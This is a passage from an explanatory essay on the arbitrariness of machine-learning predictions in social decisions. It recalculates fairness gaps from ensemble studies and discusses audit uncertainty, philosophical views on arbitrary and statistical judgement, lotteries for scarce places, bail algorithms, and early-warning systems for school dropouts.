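| Old Adult, women / men: false positive rate | 4% / 14% | 1% / 4% |
| Old Adult, women / men: false negative rate | 46% / 37% | 46% / 29% |
| HMDA, Hispanic or Latino / others: false positive rate | 35% / 42% | 19% / 37% |
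| HMDA, Hispanic or Latino / others: false negative rate | 13% / 11% | 4% / 2% |

These rates are approximate because they come from rounded averages. But the Old Adult rates are close to the false negative rates Chen and colleagues measured on the same census data, 45% for women and 39% for men.

The recalculation reverses the main example of an improvement. The published figures show the models missing high-earning men more often than high-earning women, and the ensemble narrowing the gap from 6.3 to 4.1 points. Under the usual definition, the models missed high-earning women more often, and the ensemble widened the gap from about 10 points to about 17 because it missed fewer of the men but just as many of the women. The published gap runs in the opposite direction because few women in the data earn more than $50,000, so missing 46% of them affects only 5% of all women, while missing 37%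 of high-earning men affects 12% of all men.

Predictions on the Broward County data are not close to fair by this measure either. Among defendants who were rearrested, a single model was 16 percentage points more likely to classify White defendants as low-risk than non-White defendants, and the ensemble was 21 points more likely to do so.

The claim about most datasets holds up better for single models than for the ensemble. Cooper and colleagues report 16 comparisons between groups for random forests. After recalculation, 10 of the 16 have gaps between groups of no more than 5 points in both false positive and false negative rates. For example, a model that predicts which credit card holders in Taiwan will default has false positive rates of 9% for women and 11% for men, and false negative rates of 63% and 62%. But among the people whom the abstaining ensemble classifies, only about five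 of the 16 comparisons have gaps that small. Several popular datasets show little unfairness of this kind, but the two best known, Broward County and Old Adult, show a good deal. Letting the ensemble abstain reduced arbitrariness but usually made the gaps larger.

### The people without a prediction

Abstention lowers the error rate mainly by removing people whom the models often misclassify. If the models split evenly about someone, half of them are wrong whatever the outcome. On Old Adult, the error rate among the people without a prediction was close to 40%, compared with 17% for single models on everyone and 8% for the ensemble on the people it classified.

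The drop from 17% to 8% therefore overstates the improvement. The ensemble abstained for about 23% of people. With an error rate of 40% for them and 8% for the rest, the overall error rate would be between 15% and 16%, not much better than a single model's.

The ensemble also doesn't abstain evenly. The published figures imply that it gave no prediction for about 41% of high earners of either sex, but for only 7% of lower-earning women and 23% of lower-earning men. A fairness metric computed on the remaining people therefore covers a group that is easier to predict and quite different from the full population. If a lender used such an ensemble, its staff would have to decide the difficult applications, and applicants would care about the fairness of those decisions too. Cooper and colleagues think that abstaining more often for one group may be better than making more arbitrary and inaccurate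 predictions about it. That seems reasonable if the staff decide well, but the experiments don't test this.

Removing the people about whom models disagree can also reveal a gap that arbitrary classifications were hiding. A coin flip misclassifies half the people in every group, so its error rates are equal across groups. The more a model's classifications resemble coin flips, the closer the groups' error rates will be, so equal error rates can be a sign that a model is arbitrary for everyone. This effect probably helps explain why the recalculated false negative gap for random forests in Broward County grows from 12 points for single models to 27 points for the ensemble.

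Abstention does not prevent errors caused by outcome noise. In the invented town where everyone has a 60% chance of rearrest, the ensemble would never abstain, but 40% of its classifications would be wrong. Cooper and colleagues found some people in the real data whom nearly all the models misclassified. In Broward County, the ensemble of random forests abstained on more than half of defendants and still misclassified 23% to 24% of the rest.

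### One model or the average of many

Most people are judged by one deployed model, so a small average gap across retrained models may matter little to them. Suppose half of all retrained models have false positive rates of 35% for one group and 15% for another, and the other half have the reverse. The average is 25% for both groups, but whichever model a court adopts will have a gap of 20 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their average for single models may not describe any model that someone could use. Their ensemble avoids this problem because a court could deploy it as a single system.

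To find out whether its current model has a gap, a court should test that model on new defendants. The average gap across retrained models is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a dataset and method tend to produce a gap, because testing one model can be misleading. Suppose the gaps of retrained models follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who trains one model and ignores the direction of the gap will find a gap of 4 points on average, even though the training process favours neither group. If the gaps instead vary around 15 points, retraining more models will give a better estimate of that 15-point gap but won't remove it.

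The Broward County models are closer to the second case. Cooper and colleagues describe large gaps in both directions among 1,010 random forests. In the forest with the largest false positive gap against non-White defendants, 20.1% of all non-White defendants and 10.1% of all White defendants were false positives. In the forest with the largest gap in the other direction, the shares were 17.4% and 21.2%. Given the base rates above, the false positive rates were about 39% and 17% in the first forest and 34% and 35% in the second. The gap in these rates therefore ranged from more than 20 points against non-White defendants to almost none in the forest reported as the worst for White defendants.

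Training a neural network repeatedly on the same records can produce different models, because training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the computer processes the records. Cooper and colleagues avoided methods with this kind of randomness to study the effect of the sample alone. According to Zhang and Chu's *Same Model, Different People* (2026), Ganesh and co-authors found in 2023 that such randomness makes fairness metrics vary substantially between training runs. A developer who trains a model twice on the same records may therefore get two different audit results.

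Long and colleagues argued in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) that methods designed only for accuracy and group fairness can increase predictive multiplicity, where similarly accurate models classify the same person differently, while the usual metrics still look good. For example, error rates were equalised between the invented groups A and B by reversing 37.5% of group A's classifications at random. Two runs of that model would agree about a member of group A with a probability of only 0.625² + 0.375², or 53%.

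### Retrained models and the COMPAS tool

The Broward County results cannot show whether COMPAS itself was fair. Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the public records of people whom COMPAS had scored. Those models lacked the questionnaire answers that COMPAS uses, and their threshold of 0.5 differed from the cutoff that ProPublica applied to COMPAS scores. The county also used one fixed tool rather than retraining it on a new sample for each defendant. The 21-point gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS's false positive rates is therefore a fact about the tool in those years, however other models might have performed.

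Cooper and colleagues note that their gaps of 2 to 3 points in Broward County are far smaller than ProPublica's. Part of the difference comes from the calculation. If we count ProPublica's false positives as a share of all Black and all white defendants, its gap shrinks from 21 points to about 8. Under the usual definition of the false positive rate, the gap for single logistic regressions rises from 2 points to 8. The remaining difference, 8 points versus 21, could be explained without model arbitrariness, by the features, the threshold, the grouping of defendants by race or the way the tool was built.

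### How uncertain a measured gap is

Even if a model never changes, its measured gap depends on who happens to be in the test set. The standard error of a difference between two error rates r₁ and r₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, is

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 300 people without the outcome in each of two groups, and the true false positive rate is 20% in both. The standard error of the measured gap between the groups is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/300), or 3.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. The auditor could easily measure a gap of 5 points when there is none, or miss a real gap of 5 points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 3,100 people without the outcome in each group.

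A false positive rate is calculated only from people without the outcome, so its precision depends on fewer people than the test set contains. A test set of 20% to 30% of the Broward County records has between about 260 and 390 White defendants without a new arrest. With recalculated rates of 29% and 21%, the 95% interval for the gap extends 5 to 7 points either way, so the 8-point gap is barely distinguishable from zero in a single test set. If all 6,167 defendants are in a test set at some point, the interval narrows to about 3 points either way, and the gap is clear. ProPublica could test COMPAS on every record, and the interval around the 21-point gap for COMPAS is also about 3 points either way.

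Training more models on the same records doesn't remove this uncertainty. The three random forests with the largest false positive gaps against non-White defendants were all tested on the same one of ten test sets, which suggests that the people in that set contributed to the gaps. Cooper and colleagues also trained more than a million models on a German credit dataset of 690 people, using 1,000 test sets. On average, 18% of women were false positives, but this share still had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across test sets. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to support reliable generalisations.

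### The same model on different hardware

Zhang and Chu tested how a much smaller source of variation, the computer's arithmetic, affects a fairness audit. They kept the model, the records, the threshold and the audit's code the same. Different chips and settings round numbers differently. If a person's score is extremely close to the threshold, a tiny rounding difference can reverse the classification.

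The experiments used public data on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission, and tested three standard types of model and two language models. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, 32-bit arithmetic gave the same 204,204 classifications as the more precise 64-bit arithmetic on three different chips. A faster setting, which rounds more coarsely, changed 41 classifications on one chip and 39 on another. About 22 people were in both sets, so whose classification changed depended partly on the chip.

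These changes were too rare to affect the audits much. In the tests Zhang and Chu planned in advance, changing only the arithmetic altered none of the 228 results. When they weighted the survey data to represent the population, one gap moved from 4.999 points to just over the 5-point limit for passing.

Methods for running a model with fewer computing resources had larger effects. Some of these also round the model's weights, which changes the model slightly. When Zhang and Chu ran a language model with 24 billion parameters using 8-bit numbers, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. The gap between the shares of men and women classified as employed fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, so the model passed an audit with a limit of 5 points that it had failed at higher precision. But when they adjusted the threshold so that both versions classified the same number of people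 as employed, the 8-bit version failed too. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from classifying more people as employed, and Zhang and Chu don't claim that 8-bit arithmetic makes a model fairer.

Sampling error was a good guide to which results could change. Zhang and Chu looked at 60 pass-or-fail results for the smaller language model and two of the standard types of model. The sampling interval included the passing limit in 17 of them. Running the model in different ways switched six of those 17 between pass and fail, and none of the other 43. For the larger language model, two of five such results switched, and none of the other 15. An auditor who reports only "pass" or "fail" hides how close the result was. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors choose the hardware settings, groups, weights and tests before they see any scores, and report how much the result varies across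 those settings separately from its sampling error.

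## Is it unfair to decide a person's case by an arbitrary prediction?

When models retrained on different samples split almost evenly on whether a defendant will reoffend, as they did for many people in Broward County, the choice of sample in effect decides the prediction. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, unless one institution after another makes the same decision about the person. They mostly discuss hiring and lending, and they make an exception for criminal justice, where they think the stakes create a duty to be accurate. In a criminal case, it is natural to think that an arbitrary prediction wrongs the defendant even if it turns out to be right.

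Their argument has five steps:

1. A decision is arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims worse than another method that the evidence favours.
2. Employers and lenders don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own aims well.
3. So an arbitrary rejection does not in itself wrong the applicant.
4. Shutting a person out of much of an important field, such as employment, does serious harm and needs a justification.
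5. An arbitrary method provides no justification, so the exclusion is wrong when many institutions reject the same person on that basis.

Creel and Hellman reach the definition in step 1 by rejecting the alternatives. If "arbitrary" meant unpredictable, a lender would act wrongly only if it had announced criteria and applicants had relied on them. If it meant following no rule, a model could not be arbitrary, because it always follows one. The rule may be too complex for anyone to understand, but they think people want explanations for reasons other than arbitrariness. An explanation can expose the use of race, show applicants what to improve, or let them correct a false record of bankruptcy. If "arbitrary" meant bad for society or for the applicant, the lender's fault would be neglecting a duty to them, not arbitrariness.

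Step 2 is the most important step in the argument. An applicant's complaint that a bank used a poor method implies that the bank has a duty to her to make more money. Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. They give the same answer to an applicant who objects that the bank approved someone just like her. The two applicants are alike only with respect to the bank's purpose, so she is again complaining that the method serves that purpose badly.

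By this definition, a model picked from many equally accurate ones isn't arbitrary, because none of the others would serve the lender better, though the lender has no reason to prefer it to them. Picking a model this way is therefore even easier to excuse on this view than using a badly designed one.

### The same rejection everywhere

An applicant rejected under one employer's odd criteria may still be hired by another employer with different ones. Automation weakens that protection. According to Creel and Hellman, more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening vendor, HireVue, in 2021. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) puts the share at over 60% in 2023. Competing vendors may not help much if they train on the same few datasets, since their models may then make the same mistakes.

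Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten are qualified. One model finds every qualified applicant except Juan, and another finds every one except Alice. The models are equally accurate, but if ten employers all use the first, all ten reject Juan. Creel and Hellman recommend that employers keep both models and pick one at random for each decision. Each employer would still make one mistake on average, but the chance that all ten reject Juan would fall to 1 in 1,024.

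They say that picking a model at random also works when the exclusion isn't arbitrary, but that claim is too strong. Random choice helps only people about whom the models disagree. If every model rejects a reliable borrower because nobody recorded the fact that makes her reliable, the lender will reject her whichever model it picks.

### Reasons, respect and due process

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject step 3. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, they argue that making a serious decision about a person for no good reason disrespects her, even if she can apply elsewhere. For example, few people would tolerate a lender who decided loan applications by flipping a coin.

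Creel and Hellman can reply that many people regard lotteries as a prime example of fair procedure. A lender who uses one because it seems the fairest way to distribute loans has a reason. This reply works for a lottery that a lender chooses and announces, but a model whose prediction depends on the training sample is different, because the institution presents the prediction as a finding about the applicant. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) compares such models to a judge who secretly flips coins to decide when to restrict speech. Nobody can hold the judge to account, because nobody can tell which decisions were coin flips. An institution could reduce this secrecy by measuring self-consistency and telling people when retrained models would have disagreed about them.

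The objection is even stronger against the state. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that US due process often requires government decisions to have a rational basis because the government has a monopoly, so a person it turns down can't go to a competitor. This is close to Creel and Hellman's own worry about exclusion. A welfare agency with a single model can shut a person out of everything it offers, even if no other institution uses that model. So even if step 3 is right about lenders with many competitors, it does little to defend arbitrary decisions by courts, welfare offices or child protection agencies.

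Others think that decision-makers owe people more than a rational method. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe each person a duty of consideration, which covers what they try to find out and how they act on it. They think that decision-makers who use opaque systems sometimes violate this duty. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* is sceptical of demands for reasons, because the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. It recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead.

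Some lawmakers agree that people should be given reasons. Babic and Cohen (2024) cite the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Canada's Bill C-27 of 2022, which would have made organisations disclose "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". US lenders must also explain why they refuse a loan.

Explanations of this kind don't reveal whether the choice of model was arbitrary. A bank can truthfully say that it refused a loan because of the applicant's short credit history, even when it would have approved her using an equally accurate model that gave that history less weight. She learns how the bank's model produced its prediction, but to justify the refusal, the bank would also have to say why it uses that model and not the other.

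### Judging one person by the record of others

Even a perfectly stable model bases its predictions about a person on what happened to others who resemble them. Philosophers and lawyers worried about this long before machine learning. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes Mrs Smith, who breaks both legs when a taxi weaving across the road forces her into a parked car. The town has two taxi companies, and she doesn't know which one the taxi belonged to. If Red Cab runs 60% of the taxis, it is probably to blame, and civil courts normally require no more than that. Yet many people feel that Mrs Smith shouldn't win on this evidence alone. The example is based on a real case, in which a woman sued the only bus company licensed to run on the road where a bus had caused her accident. The judge wouldn't let the jury consider her claim because she had no direct evidence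 that the bus belonged to that company.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson argues that a verdict based only on statistics is unjust because it could be correct only by luck. A witness who saw a red taxi would say "red" because the taxi was red, whereas the figure of 60% would be the same whichever company's driver had caused the crash.

The obvious reply is that courts should make as few mistakes as possible. Shaviro makes this argument in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, using a version of the case with buses and a probability of 80%. In 100 cases like Mrs Smith's, ruling against Red Cab would produce about 40 wrong verdicts, and ruling for it about 60. A court that considers one kind of mistake worse can demand more certainty. If a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the required probability is 19/(19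 + 1), or 95%, by the same formula that sets the threshold for a risk score.

This reply addresses how many mistakes are made but not who bears them. Red Cab would pay for all 100 accidents, including the 40 that Green Cab caused. Predictions based on group frequencies can have the same effect. If a court detains everyone under 25 because police rearrest 55% of them, and releases everyone else, then everyone it detains who would not have been rearrested is under 25.

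Still, a court can't apply Thomson's standard directly to predictions, because a future rearrest can't cause present evidence in the way that a taxi's colour can cause a witness to say "red". The nearest equivalent is evidence of something in the person that may lead to the outcome, such as a stated plan. The Dutch survey collected evidence of this kind by asking people whether they hoped to have a child, and their answers improved the predictions. Courts rarely have comparable evidence, since few defendants say they plan to reoffend. If courts may predict at all, they will have to rely largely on what similar people did.

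A more general problem with the demand to treat people as individuals is that all reasoning from past cases to a new one relies on generalisations, so a rule against them would exclude nearly all evidence. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of an insurer that charges a skilled driver more because she drives a bright red sports car, a type of car that is often in accidents. She objects that she is nothing like the other owners. The insurer could give her a driving test, but the result would be informative only because people who did well on such tests had fewer accidents. Similarly, a court believes an eyewitness partly because people usually see colours correctly in good light.

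We can still make the more modest demand that institutions not ignore relevant facts they could easily obtain. Software often fails to meet it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated system for deciding who should get a state-funded caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee. No retraining was involved and the system may have been consistent, but it had no field for the amputation, which mattered most.

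### Lotteries for scarce places

When an institution has too few places for everyone who deserves one, Jain and colleagues recommend using chance openly. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a person's entitlement, as a matter of fairness, to a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it outright to either ignores the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims call for equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance. A fair lottery should therefore give better odds to people with stronger claims.

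Suppose eight unemployed people want two places on a training programme. Each has a score for the risk of still being unemployed in a year, and we treat the score as the strength of the person's claim. In the weighted lottery, the programme draws one person with a probability proportional to the score, then draws again from the other seven. The numbers are invented:

| Score | Chance if the two highest scores win | Chance in a weighted lottery | Chance in a partial lottery |
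|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.52 | 100% | 33% | 52% |
| 0.48 | 0% | 31% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Expected share of places going to people who would otherwise stay unemployed | 66% | 49% | 65% |

More than half the time, the weighted lottery leaves out the person with by far the strongest claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker raises this objection to Broome. If a patient with a 1% chance of survival won a kidney over one with a 99% chance, the lottery itself would seem very unfair. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the highest scorers and fills the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff. In the table, the top scorer gets a place outright, and the next two people draw for the other one.

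The partial lottery has little downside because those two people have almost the same score. It also spreads rejections. If four programmes choose by the same scores, all four reject the person at 0.48, but if each holds its own partial lottery, the chance that all four reject that person is 0.52⁴, or about 7%.

Jain and colleagues tested a related method on records of unemployed people in Switzerland, with places for a quarter of them. They trained 11 models on resampled data. Anyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place. A lottery distributed the remaining places, with odds that depended on how many models had ranked a person that high. With random forests, about a third of the places went by lottery. People who stayed unemployed for at least a year got 64.1% of all places, compared with 64.3% when every place went to the highest scorers. With decision trees, which disagreed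 far more, about three quarters of the places went by lottery, and this lowered the share from 62.9% to 61.5%.

The main objection is that a lottery discards information. A person whom nine of 11 models rank in the top quarter is probably a better choice than one whom only two rank there, and an institution that added up the models' votes would always choose the first. Jain and colleagues answer that this loss may not be real, because the scores are so uncertain. Their results don't quite support this, since the lottery did slightly worse than choosing the people with the highest scores with all three types of model they tried. But the loss was between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points, which someone who thinks that people near the cutoff deserve a chance could reasonably accept, although there is no reason to accept it if all that matters is how many people the programme helps.

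None of this applies to a court deciding whom to detain. Jain and colleagues say that randomising would be unfair there, because a defendant's case doesn't compete with anyone else's and the court must judge it separately. When models disagree about a defendant, a court could give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, for example by using the lowest of 78 scores, or use an ensemble that abstains and leaves the case to a judge.

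### Leaving the case to a person

A human reviewer would have noticed that an amputee needs help. People can also give reasons and listen to objections, but they are inconsistent too. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that trained judges often disagree about the same case, and that they depart from their own earlier decisions in similar cases. The paper gives no rates for either, so it is hard to say whether a defendant near the threshold is better off with a judge or with a randomly chosen model. Judges' inconsistency is also harder to observe. A developer can retrain a model 101 times and count the votes, but normally only one judge decides whether to release a defendant, so nobody learns what 100 others would have done.

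Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that bureaucracies adopted fixed rules, written reasons and appeals partly because institutions have long known that human minds are black boxes. They are replying to people who conclude from this opacity that we shouldn't hold models to a higher standard. Models mostly replace these bureaucratic procedures rather than one person's free judgement, so a fair comparison is with a human decision that has the same protections.

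One advantage of human inconsistency is that a person whom one employer rejects may do better with the next. Jain and colleagues don't consider this inconsistency a substitute for a lottery, because people's decisions vary without regard to the strength of anyone's claim. Shared prejudices can also make many employers reject the same people.

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 358 members of the public in the US what they would prefer. Each person read about a model used for one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax or upgrading airline passengers, and rated its fairness. They rated it again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but gave some people different answers.

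On average, the ratings didn't change significantly. On a seven-point scale, respondents became slightly less confident that the model's decisions would be good and fair (by 0.12 points), but slightly more willing to say that using it was appropriate (by 0.13 points). The survey is only weak evidence that model arbitrariness doesn't bother people, because the idea is hard to grasp and the situations were hypothetical. Meyer and colleagues also never told respondents that their own result depended on the choice of model, and expect that doing so would have lowered the ratings.

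Respondents had much clearer views about what to do when the two models disagree. Meyer and colleagues asked them to choose between pairs of options, some of which cost a little extra. Respondents chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when it was offered, and even more often when the stakes were high. They chose a random decision 27.9% of the time when it was offered. They also disliked using the original model, but usually preferred it to a random decision. Training a more complex model was fairly popular.

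This is awkward for both proposals to randomise, because an institution that used a lottery might lose people's trust even if the lottery was fair. Human review has a practical limit too, since models can disagree about a large share of cases, as the random forests did in Broward County. Meyer and colleagues point out that if people have to decide that many cases, much of the saving from using a model disappears, and it might be better not to use one.

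Respondents' preference for the original model over a random decision is puzzling, because Meyer and colleagues see no mathematical difference between the two for someone who faces the model once and doesn't know what it will predict. But if she is rejected and applies elsewhere, each random decision gives her a new chance, while an institution using the same model rejects her again. The survey described only one institution at a time, so respondents had little reason to think about repeated applications.

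## Can predictions that often fail for individuals still be worth using?

The main argument for using weak predictions is that an agency with more applicants than places has to choose somehow, and predictions that are often wrong may still help it choose better than its current method. The model has to rank applicants better than that method does, but it doesn't have to be right about each of them.

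Suppose 1,000 people register at a job centre, 150 of them would still be unemployed in a year without help, and the centre has 100 places on a training course. If it gives out the places at random, about 15 will go to people in that group of 150, or 10% of them. If it gives the places to the 100 people with the highest risk scores, and 30 of those are in the group, the course reaches 20% of them, twice the share with the same number of places.

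This model is poor by the usual measures. Its R² is about 0.02, close to the median that Cantrell and colleagues found for life outcomes. If we treat the 100 people as predicted to stay unemployed, its accuracy is 81%, lower than the 85% from predicting that nobody will.

Random choice is an easy method to beat, though. If caseworkers using their own judgement already reach 27 of the 150, the score adds only three people. The benefit also depends on how well the course works. If it gets one in ten needy participants into work, reaching 15 more means only one or two more people with jobs.

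Real scores can do better than the invented one. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) trained a model on German records of people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. It predicted how long they would be out of work with an R² of only 0.15. Yet the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells included 28% of those who were unemployed for over a year, nearly three times as many as a random 10% would. The 25% with the longest predicted spells included 56% of them.

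### Judges and an algorithm for bail

The best-known estimate of what a better ranking could achieve comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial with an algorithm's. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The study also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

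An algorithm of modest accuracy can reduce crime without changing the number of people in jail only if it ranks defendants by risk better than judges do. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, cites it as evidence that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. Jailing some of those high-risk defendants and releasing an equal number of low-risk ones would therefore reduce crime.

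This claim is hard to test because court records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. The algorithm might recommend releasing someone with a harmless record whom the judge jailed after hearing a threat in the courtroom. If we assumed that this person would behave like released defendants with similar records, we would make the algorithm look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, which gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 270 of them commit crimes. A strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 216 of them commit crimes. To match the strict judge's 800 releases, the algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. If 70 of those 100 committed crimes, only 200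 of the remaining 800 did, 16 fewer than under the strict judge. We know every outcome in this comparison because the lenient judge released all 900.

However, this comparison can test only rules that jail more people than the lenient judge does. Both headline figures involve releasing some defendants whom judges jailed, so they depend on assumptions about what those defendants would have done if released. Judges would also have to follow the algorithm to achieve the gains. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites Cowgill and Stevenson's argument that officials might ignore predictions that conflict with their own priorities.

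### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions, a practice they call predictive optimization. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight, including COMPAS, HireVue's hiring software and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. They raise seven objections and conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise.

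Some of the objections depend on low accuracy. To see which, we can imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly for everyone it scores:

| Objection | Example | If predictions were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student will leave school because of a move to another city, so tutoring won't help | Remains |
| The recorded outcome differs from what matters | Courts predict arrests instead of crimes | Remains |
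| The training data don't match the people scored | Some courts use a pretrial tool although violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common there as in its training data | Disappears |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS does no better than a model with two features | Disappears |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants | Error gaps disappear, but the inequality behind them remains |
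| People can't effectively contest decisions | Dutch authorities using a predictive algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Partly remains |
| People adapt their behaviour to the score | Kidney patients could gain from neglecting their health | Partly remains |

The first objection in the table is the most damaging to the argument from ranking. In 2015, Kleinberg and others argued that some policy problems need only a prediction, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella works whenever it rains, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem like this. Some people respond to help better than others, and decisions can change the outcome. They cite evidence that setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. If the 30 needy people on the job centre's course are out of work because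 of illnesses that training can't address, choosing them by risk may do less good than choosing at random.

Perfect predictions would have prevented the false accusations in the Netherlands. But people would still need a way to contest the rule itself, for example by arguing that a predicted arrest is no reason to jail anyone. Even with perfect predictions, a proposal to allocate kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant would have given people with kidney problems less reason to look after themselves, because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one. Other kinds of adaptation, such as opening unnecessary credit cards to raise a credit score, are mainly a problem of accuracy.

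Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight cases. This shows the problems are common, but not how serious they are in each case. For more than half of the 56 combinations of system and objection, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, sometimes because companies disclose little. Several of the objections also apply to the alternatives to prediction. Judges can't observe unreported crimes either, and people can adapt their behaviour to any fixed rule.

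Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm. They therefore disagree with the bail study partly about what to compare an algorithm with. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it with judges who keep making the same kind of decision, while Wang and colleagues would also consider helping defendants get to court or abolishing money bail. For scarce goods, they suggest partial lotteries, simple published priority categories, or making the good less scarce.

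### Better predictions or more places

An agency that wants to help more people can pay for a better model or for more places in its program. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares these options using the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain in total benefit from a small increase in places divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the ratio is above 1, adding places does more good than improving the model.

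Suppose a programme can serve a share α of the population, and its model explains a share γ² of the variance in how much people would benefit. If the benefits follow a bell curve and a linear regression, the ratio is approximately

γ / α

For example, if a school district can tutor 1% of its pupils and its model explains 4% of the variance, γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.2/0.01, or 20. A small increase in the share of pupils with a tutor does about 20 times as much good as an equal increase in γ. When there are very few places, a better model can improve only a few choices, and many of the pupils left out would benefit nearly as much as those chosen. The result applies only while more people would benefit than the programme can serve.

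The ratio leaves out costs, so the agency has to add them. In this example, tutoring more pupils is the better investment unless an extra point of access costs more than 20 times as much as an extra point of γ. It could cost that much, since a state can develop one model for all its schools but has to pay every tutor every year. Perdomo points out that better prediction is also expensive, because it usually requires new features from surveys or tests, which intrude on people's privacy.

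Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues apply the same idea to agencies that want to find as many of the worst-off as possible. They prove that when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, a small increase in the share of people screened finds at least as many of those at risk as an equal increase in R². The proof assumes that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, that between 3% and 50% of people are at risk, and that the agency can screen no more people than are at risk. Better prediction matters most near the two extremes. When R² is close to 0, even a weak score is a big improvement on choosing at random. When R² is close to 1 and the agency can screen exactly as many people as are at risk, only the remaining errors in the ranking keep some of them from getting help.

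In the German data, about 15% of jobseekers stayed unemployed for over a year, so an agency that screened 10% of jobseekers could find at most two thirds of the long-term unemployed, even with perfect predictions. With the actual model, it would find 28% of them by screening 10% of jobseekers and 56% by screening 25%. Screening more people with the weak model would therefore bring nearly three quarters of the gain from perfect predictions at 10% screening. To find 75% of the long-term unemployed, the agency would need to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. That is a lot of extra work, but it would need to screen 75% if it chose people at random.

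Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree with at most four questions per person, which fits on a single sheet of paper. It identified 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model, depending on how many people the agency screened. An agency could make up for this by screening a few more people, and caseworkers could explain the tree to anyone who asked.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

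More than half of US public schools had some kind of early warning system for dropouts by 2015. One of the largest ran in Wisconsin from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features, such as test scores and family income, to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled students as low, moderate or high risk.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of records. It ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk. So most students labeled high risk graduated on time, but they were about ten times as likely to miss on-time graduation as students labeled low risk.

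It is much less clear that the labels helped anyone. Students got a high-risk label if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below a cutoff. Students just above and just below the cutoff were nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would measure the label's effect. Among 1,888 students near the cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −2 to 12, so the label may have been very useful or made no difference. An earlier randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools found a small reduction in chronic absence after one year, but no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

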